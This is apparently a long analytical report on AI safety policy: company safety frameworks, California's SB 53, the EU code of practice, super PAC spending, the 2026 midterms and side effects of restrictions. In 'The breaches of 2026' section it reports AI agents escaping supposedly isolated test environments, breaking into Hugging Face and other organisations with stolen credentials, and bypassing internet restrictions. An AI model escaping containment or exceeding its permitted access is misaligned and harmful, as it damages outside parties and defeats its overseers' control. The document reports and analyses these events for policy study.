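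All twelve developers published their first framework before any law required one. The earliest cases fit the second explanation best. Anthropic had worked on the idea with METR, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employed many safety researchers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written mainly for regulators, still says that its approach draws on a proposal "first introduced by METR". But governments may have affected the dates, since OpenAI published a month after one summit and DeepMind just before the next.

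The seven frameworks of early 2025 are much harder to explain without governments. Companies had agreed at Seoul to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and most of the seven published within days of it. Safety staff at seven companies would be unlikely to finish at the same time by chance. Preparation for the EU AI Act might explain why they published in 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for why they published in February, because the Act's duties for their models did not begin until August.

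By a rough calculation, the deadline may have brought the twelfth framework forward by nearly a year and a half. Before Seoul, companies had been publishing about one framework every three months. At that pace the other nine would have taken 27 months, until August 2026, but they were all out by about March 2025. The estimate could be too high, because companies might have sped up anyway as more competitors published, or too low, because some of the nine might never have published.

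Companies willing to publish a framework were also more likely to sign at Seoul, so the fact that all twelve had signed is weak evidence that signing led them to publish. The timing is better evidence. It suggests that safety researchers developed the practice, a few sympathetic companies tried it, and governments got others to copy it through a voluntary promise with a set date. If binding law had been the main cause, more developers should have started publishing frameworks after August 2025, but none did.

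### Laws that followed company practice

The laws mostly require what leading companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposed transparency law. All of them include four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks and take steps to reduce them. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while the modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

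Bills also lost their most demanding parts before they passed. SB 53 lost its outside audits, and New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing high-risk models and a requirement for outside evaluation. Illinois is an exception because its law requires developers to use outside evaluators, which most companies had not been doing.

California's emergency services office receives incident reports under SB 53. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the office also acknowledges that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice before the law. It justifies the law by saying that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

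A law like this could bring in companies that had not adopted the practice, stop early adopters from abandoning it, or change nothing. SB 53 has probably done little to bring in new companies. It requires only developers above its thresholds for both computing power and revenue to publish a framework. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed the computing threshold of 10^26 operations by May 2026. They came from OpenAI and xAI, which both already had frameworks. These estimates may miss some models, since companies often keep their computing power secret, and Anthropic regards itself as covered by the law. But DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no public framework, were not among the developers that CSIS expected the law to reach.

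When Anthropic announced its plan for complying with SB 53, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 did not prevent this, because the pledge was in a different document from the compliance plan.

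### Two documents for each company

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI likewise published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, would still guide how it handled the most serious risks.

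SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the law. They can revise a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This should reduce silent changes like those Zhu found in voluntary frameworks, but only in the frameworks the law requires. A company can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary framework and withdraw them when it likes.

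Some changes in the compliance documents are clearly due to law. OpenAI's document defines severe harm with almost the same thresholds for deaths and damage as SB 53. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, although in April 2025 OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. The EU's code covers manipulation, and CSIS found that none of the American bills do. It is hard to see why OpenAI would have put the subject back at this point, in this document, without the European rules.

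The European rules got OpenAI to write about the risk of manipulation, but there is little sign yet that they led the company to test for it. OpenAI sets out three tiers of danger for each of the other risks in the document but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Laws also influence evaluators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer can copy, is based primarily on the EU's code. A company that adopts it would be following both European policy and an American nonprofit, so it would make little sense to credit only one of them.

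#### The first accusation under SB 53

Less than six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

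OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Before 2026, a company accused of breaking its own framework risked only criticism, but OpenAI now had to defend its conduct as lawful. Having to defend its exact words also gives a company a reason to write vaguer ones. Three months later, OpenAI named its new document as its framework under SB 53, though it did not connect that decision to the dispute.

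### Who signed the European code

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet mandatory duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 signatories at the launch in 2025. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Meta did not sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

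Seven of the twelve developers with frameworks signed at least the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to a more detailed version of what they already did. They also had a commercial reason to sign, since the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected more to the copyright and transparency rules than to the safety rules.

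Mistral is the most promising example of a law influencing a company that had held back on safety. It signed the Seoul commitments but never published a safety framework, and the French government had opposed binding rules partly on its behalf. Mistral then signed the whole European code. If its models are powerful enough for the code's safety chapter to apply, it must send a framework to the AI Office. The public may never see that framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral has changed its safety practices or only produced the required documents.

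### Did voluntary promises delay binding rules?

The critic who replied to Muehlhauser argued that companies' frameworks had delayed rules that don't rely on companies to supervise themselves. The first American law to require frameworks did not take effect until 29 months after seven companies made their promises to the White House in July 2023.

The promises were also weak. A year after the companies made them, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's rewards for finding flaws did not cover flaws in its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the promise was so vague that this arguably still complied with it.

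The companies' promises delayed binding rules only if some government would otherwise have acted sooner. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models, and its divisions over regulation are enough to explain why. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected, in the passage CSIS quotes, that a bill aimed only at the largest models might give people a false sense of security. He did not argue there that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy did try to replace binding EU rules with codes of conduct, but they failed.

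Britain fits the critics' argument better, since Sunak collected promises from companies and no law on frontier AI followed. But his white paper had ruled out a new law before the companies made them.

Defenders of the promises told Transformer that the promises let policymakers see prototypes of future rules, and this has turned out to be largely correct. SB 53's central duty is to publish and follow a framework, a type of document that companies had been writing for two years. METR, which did the most to promote frameworks, did not present them as a substitute for law either. Its policy director, Chris Painter, said there would eventually have to be "external assessments with teeth".

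However, the companies' frameworks may have limited what legislators asked for. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a lock-in effect once it had passed in a mild form, with bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moving towards it. Without the frameworks, legislators might have demanded more, but they might also have passed nothing, since companies would have called every duty untested. SB 1047 went well beyond the frameworks and was vetoed, which is some reason to think that legislators lost little in practice by taking the milder approach.

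### Safety-minded founders

People who worried about AI's dangers helped found two of the leading developers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI to benefit humanity. In 2021 a group of its former employees founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety. They argued that a careful company at the frontier can show that a precaution is commercially practical, and so put pressure on rivals to copy it.

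Anthropic has some evidence for this. It published the first of the twelve frameworks, and two of its main competitors followed within eight months. It also announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Support from an AI company makes it easier for a governor to sign such a bill if he worries about driving those companies away.

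Critics say these founders also sped up the race. OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the commercial rush into AI, and Anthropic became a strong competitor to OpenAI. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the first SB 53 dispute, as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in coding. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

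Without the two companies, investors would have put some of that roughly $183 billion into other AI developers. Google and Meta also had the staff and money to build similar models. But Google was slow to release its chatbots until it had to compete with ChatGPT, so the race might well have started later. Anthropic also cited competition as its reason for weakening its pledge to pause. If its founders deserve credit for spreading frameworks, they also deserve some blame for the competition that has since weakened those frameworks.

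Founding a company is not lobbying, so this does not count directly against policy advocacy. But it matters for the movement as a whole, because some of the same people and donors supported both.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's later legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Also in July 2026,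 Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from tests and broken into three outside organisations.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest-scoring frameworks of the twelve. The Hugging Face attack also began during a test for dangerous abilities, one of the main safety practices that the movement had asked developers to adopt. OpenAI had adopted the practice but had not isolated the test properly, a problem that counting frameworks or tests would not have revealed.

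#### The pauses

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access, the company paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

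Incidents explain these pauses much better than policy does. Both companies paused within weeks of suffering a breach or discovering it, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's code had made them pause before.

Legal pressure may still have contributed. On 4 August, two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, a group of state attorneys general complained in a letter to the company, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the group believed that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

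#### How the authorities responded

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Losing control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but the Hugging Face attack was a theft of access rather than a physical harm.

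California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November. According to press accounts, the complaint makes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Both kinds of claim are far older than SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on them.

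Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops its models. If a court agrees, consumer law could make some voluntary safety promises enforceable, including those outside a company's compliance document. Companies would then have more reason to keep such promises, but they might make fewer of them.

European regulators used to depend on companies to volunteer access to their models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and issue fines. Later that month, it sent its first binding requests for information, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

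In November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed that the companies had been filing incident reports, but added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The reports can fairly be credited to the law, since the act requires them, but they were not complete enough for regulators to learn from them what had happened.

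The act's scope is also unclear. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that it would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It proposed that developers should have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 18 November, California published its own recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With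 Framework*. Requiring such monitoring would again write a leading company's practice into law, this time one that the company had strengthened after its own failure. It would also bind large developers that have not yet had such an incident and so have had less reason to act on their own.

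## Did safety advocacy provoke a political backlash?

Less than two years before these breaches, the safety movement's political prospects had looked poor. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had dismissed the summits' emphasis on safety. Some people sympathetic to the movement thought its earlier campaigns were partly to blame.

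A campaign can damage its cause by pushing for the wrong measure. Suppose a legislature considers a costly safety bill that only one party supports. Companies that had ignored the subject hire lobbyists, investors set up a political fund, and the other party comes to see AI safety as its rival's cause. When somebody proposes a cheaper and better bill two years later, these groups are already organised and defeat it. To call this a backlash, we need evidence that the opponents organised because of the first bill and then weakened or stopped a later one, since lobbying against the first bill alone is ordinary politics.

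### Leicht's warning

Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, applied this reasoning to AI soon after the Paris summit. He argued that the movement had succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI, and advocates brought them respected experts who explained the technology and warned about it. His main example was Rishi Sunak. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and their aides could find out in a minute which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. Many Republicans also associated AI safety with Biden's regulation of technology companies.

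Leicht thought the movement had none of the usual ways to make politicians care. Voters supported safety rules when pollsters asked, but did not list AI safety among their priorities. He attributed this partly to an early decision to persuade elites rather than the general public. The Democrats had not adopted the cause either, and hardly protested when Trump abandoned it, so it was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" without much help from Democrats. Congress does pass some bills quietly with votes from both parties, but these are usually cheap, and safety rules looked expensive.

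He advised the movement against renaming AI safety "AI security" while keeping the same demands, which he thought would fool nobody. He also advised against accepting what he called poisoned wins, such as broad state AI laws, another fight like the one over SB 1047, or an alliance with environmentalists against data centres. He expected opponents to blame the movement for every unpopular clause in such laws, and doubted that state laws could do much about catastrophic risk anyway. He suggested that the movement might even publicly distance itself from some of them.

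Leicht acknowledged that opinion had turned against Democrats and technology regulation in general, which would have hurt even a movement that had made no mistakes. He showed that the movement had acquired a partisan reputation, but it is harder to show that this reputation changed what governments did. Several safety groups ignored his advice, which partly tested it. Encode and the Secure AI Project later sponsored SB 53.

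### The first reversals

The campaign against SB 1047 was clearly a response to safety advocacy, since without the bill there would have been nothing to oppose. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. The dispute was more about cost than party. California still passed another bill, SB 53, a year later. The movement lost a year and most of the stricter duties, though Newsom might have rejected those duties however advocates had behaved.

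Trump's repeal of the 2023 executive order is easier to explain without the safety movement. He revoked dozens of Biden's orders on the same day, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal this one on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The complaint about left-wing ideas fits the order's sections on civil rights much better than its reporting rules for powerful models. This somewhat supports the commenter who told Muehlhauser that the order had tied extinction risk to divisive issues. The reporting rules might have had a slightly better chance of surviving in a separate order, but the change of government was probably enough to end them.

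Vance's views suggest that safety advocacy may have contributed a little to the backlash. When Trump picked him as his running mate in 2024, the AI Safety Newsletter reported that Vance had accused large technology companies of exaggerating AI's risks to justify rules that would stifle competition. He could hardly have made that accusation if nobody had been warning about the risks. But he also wanted less regulation and more openly available models, and he could have argued for both without making the accusation.

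Governments also dropped the word "safety" from the names of their summits and institutes. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, but Paris hosted the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. France chose its title before Trump won the 2024 election, so his victory cannot explain that change. In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both continued to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Britain renamed its institute days after it and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, so it was more likely trying to stay close to Washington than acting out of irritation with safety campaigners.

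### The attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their budget bill. This was an attempt at pre-emption, in which a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws. AI companies had a commercial reason to want pre-emption, because complying with fifty different sets of rules is expensive. Most of those rules had nothing to do with catastrophe, as the count of deepfake laws shows. Companies would very likely have asked for pre-emption even without the safety movement.

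The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July. The margin overstates the Senate's support for state regulation, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. But the moratorium's opponents ranged from Republican governors and state attorneys general to child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups. Leicht had warned against alliances of convenience, but this one protected the states' power to pass the laws that safety advocates wanted. Republican leaders tried again to pre-empt state laws late in 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

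Trump then signed his December order against state AI laws. Its example of a harmful law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which addresses a different problem from the catastrophic risks that concern the movement. However, a draft leaked in November had also attacked SB 53 and dismissed its premise of catastrophic risk as speculative. The draft is good evidence that SB 53, the movement's best legislative success, annoyed the administration, but weak evidence that Trump would not have signed the order without it. The administration had just tried twice to get Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and it removed the attack on SB 53 before Trump signed. New York and Illinois still passed frontier AI laws later, though the order may have discouraged other states.

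### The federal order that Trump did not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. The White House then prepared an executive order, which Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes as modest. Developers could have voluntarily shared models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and an agency would have collected information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order contained no penalties and would not have required developers to get a licence or other permission to release a model.

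Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Hours before the ceremony, his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, passed on Silicon Valley's objections by phone, and the White House cancelled the event. Trump said the next morning that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. He had not signed it when Lee wrote on 29 May, and Lee considered federal AI safety regulation on indefinite hold. In September Trump turned to a voluntary accord with the companies instead.

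This episode comes closer to the definition of a backlash than the repeal does, because an opponent of the movement helped to stop a later and much milder measure. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was frightening people into rules that would hurt its competitors. Anyone who believes this has a reason to distrust even a voluntary scheme that follows an Anthropic announcement. But an investor who disliked regulation might have made the same call even if Anthropic had never lobbied, and Trump's concern about China did not depend on the movement. There is moderate evidence that hostility to safety advocates contributed to the cancellation, but little that it was necessary.

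### The super PACs

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by more than $100 million. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* described the network's purpose as pushing back against AI regulation.

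Andreessen Horowitz had already helped finance Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, although crypto faced no comparable movement warning of human extinction. The prospect of ordinary regulation was enough to make investors fund Fairshake, and it would probably have been enough to make them fund a similar group for AI.

Safety advocacy had more influence on whom Leading the Future attacked. The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost in June 2026. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate legislators out of supporting AI safety at all.

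The attack on Bores also hurt the attackers. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Encode had campaigned for Bores's law, so Calvin had a reason to present the attack as a mistake. Bores also had a lot of money behind him, which may explain his rise just as well. The reaction inside OpenAI is better evidence that the attack backfired. So many employees objected after the race that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

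#### Public First

Supporters of stricter rules had built a rival network, Public First, with money from Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others. NDTV Profit compared the two shortly after the November election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
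| Spent on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

If these figures are right, the movement's allies spent more than its main opponents, which would have been hard to predict from Leicht's 2025 account. Anthropic's money complicates the comparison because the company may also gain commercially from rules it already follows. Both networks also spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election for his own reasons.

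The success rates in the table are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future won 85% of its races partly by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. It concentrated on primaries, where its leaders thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The network did badly in its riskier general elections. Its largest loss in a general election was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham.

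Winning candidates may not do what their donors hoped either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million helping Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a Californian Democrat it also supported, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to what the network wanted.

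Some reports of the industry's defeat mix AI with crypto. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto money in the Ohio Senate race accounts for more than $64 million of the losing total. White's totals also include spending by Public First, some of whose candidates lost. The figures mostly reflect Fairshake's heavy loss in Ohio and are little evidence of whether voters punished opponents of AI regulation.

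### Public concern and the White House accord

Leicht noted in 2025 that accidents often strengthen the case for regulation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. He did not want the movement to depend on this, because the first serious AI accident might also be a catastrophe. The accidents of July 2026 were serious but not catastrophic. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist career organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action.

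Wiblin belongs to the movement and offered this as his own reading, but other reporting fits it. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that two months before the election, lawmakers from both parties were proposing AI measures amid concern about companies losing control of their models. Wiblin also cited polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed, and in which 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. These figures make it hard to argue that the movement had turned the public against safety rules. They don't show how much the incidents changed people's minds, because that would require comparing them with polls from before July that asked the same questions.

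Coxon's resignation also shows that advocacy and events are not entirely separate. The attack on Hugging Face would have alarmed people anyway, but the movement had spent years explaining why an escaped AI system might be dangerous, and Coxon's warning repeated the movement's central claim. Without those years of explanation, more politicians might have treated the attack as an ordinary hack.

Trump resisted regulation even after the incidents. In mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Yet on 29 September he signed the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days later he chose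 Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

The accord is modest evidence against a lasting backlash. The president cancelled a voluntary safety order in May but endorsed voluntary safety measures four months later, including the outside audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. The most likely reasons are the incidents and the approaching election. Given the record of earlier voluntary commitments, some companies may not keep this one.

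### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The day after the vote, Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, gave them at least 54 Senate seats. Wiblin later counted 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. The new members include two sponsors of state AI laws whom Public First had supported, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. If sponsoring these laws provoked a backlash, it didn't ruin either man's career. But only one of their two best-known laws, Wiener's SB 53, is mainly about catastrophe, and both men ran in a very good year for Democrats.

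Many commentators saw the result as a vote against AI, but most of their evidence concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from its own exit poll that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their community. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% considered the issue crucial to their vote and another 33% considered it a major factor. Reports differ on whether the NBC question was about data centres alone or AI and data centres together, so the 56% may include people worried about AI for other reasons.

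Voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also included opposition to data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

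Most of this opposition has little to do with fear of extinction. Voters' main worry about data centres was that they would raise electricity prices, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes the buildings as a proxy for wider grievances about inequality and the power of technology billionaires. People can oppose a local data centre while dismissing concerns about superintelligence, and supporters of AI safety laws may not mind living near one.

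Opinions about AI itself were negative too. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and CBS found that people with this view tended to oppose data centres. But "harm" could mean lost jobs, fake videos, chatbots that endanger children or the end of humanity. Some politicians did mention extinction. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their products might wipe out humanity, though he was criticising their conduct as much as the danger.

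Even data centres may not have moved many votes. In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters named them the country's most important issue. Reason also pointed out that Democrats who advertised on the subject tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. Voters' leading concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Wiblin himself ranked AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing.

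The industry drew a different conclusion from the results. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it needs a broad coalition. He has a point about the Senate, and the network's allies in Congress don't need a majority to weaken or block a bill. The network also says it will spend again in 2028. However, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, argued that members of Congress will now fear angry voters more than the industry's money. Both want legislators to believe them, and no vote in the new Congress has tested either claim yet.

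### What the new Congress can do

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers. Trump wants a federal statute pre-empting state AI laws, and they can block it simply by not passing one. Some Democrats might still accept pre-emption in return for federal safety rules, since companies care a great deal about having one national standard.

Passing a new safety law will be harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If all 56 Democrats supported a bill, they would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks this is achievable because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have also pressed for action on AI. But if Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, including about 11 Republicans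 in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

The first of four ways Wiblin describes to make progress anyway is to pass measures popular enough to survive a veto. He expects wide support for making companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft and for stricter controls on chip exports. He is less sure of support for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, which would resemble the parts of SB 53 that California has already tried.

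Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills that a president finds hard to reject, such as the one that authorises defence spending each year. Wiblin would use this method to get more money for CAISI. But a president can still veto such a bill, as Trump did in December 2020, when the defence bill became law only because Congress overrode him. A proposal can also fail to get into the bill, as happened when Republicans tried to add pre-emption in 2025.

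The other two routes don't need the president's signature. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees whose views on AI it dislikes, and committees in both chambers can summon company staff to testify under oath. Wiblin suggests asking staff which models their companies are training and whether the companies have hidden any embarrassing test results. Democrats seem keen on such hearings. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would need to plant forests to supply the paper for the subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Hearings alone cannot make a developer safer, but they could produce some of the evidence that voluntary reports leave out.

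Wiblin wants development to slow while companies check whether their most capable models are safe, but he doubts that any of this would be enough to achieve that. He guesses that Congress would override a veto of a bill to require this only after another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He therefore advises some advocates to draft legislation now, so that it is ready if such an incident happens.

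## Have safety-motivated restrictions had harmful side effects?

A law that is ready when an incident happens may pass quickly, but it can still cause unintended harm. Germany's nuclear phase-out reduced the danger of reactor accidents but increased air pollution from coal. Critics say several restrictions on AI have had similar side effects, apart from the political opposition they provoked.

Some of these harms have been documented, and others are predicted by mathematical models of how companies behave. The rest are plausible, but nobody has shown that they happened. The safety movement is responsible for a harm only to the extent that safety concerns led to the restriction.

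| Possible harm | Evidence | Part played by safety concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A weak rule on companies that adapt AI models makes products less safe | Modelled | Small, since the movement's main laws cover the original developers |
| Chip controls led China to retaliate | Observed | Secondary to military rivalry |
| Chip controls sped up China's own chip industry | Partly observed | Secondary to military rivalry |
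| Chip controls made AI developers less careful | Conjectured | Secondary to military rivalry |
| Companies design products to fall just below a legal threshold | Observed for chips, conjectured for AI models | Large for the laws on AI models |
| Companies' terms of use deter outside testing | Observed, but nobody has measured how much | Mixed with commercial motives |
| Withholding a model deprives some defenders of a useful tool | Conjectured | Large |

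### Rules placed on the wrong company

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. A government can regulate either company or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which a weak rule on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. Events in the model happen in this order:

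1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The general developer chooses how safe and how capable to make its model, and pays for the work.
4. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, and pays for that.
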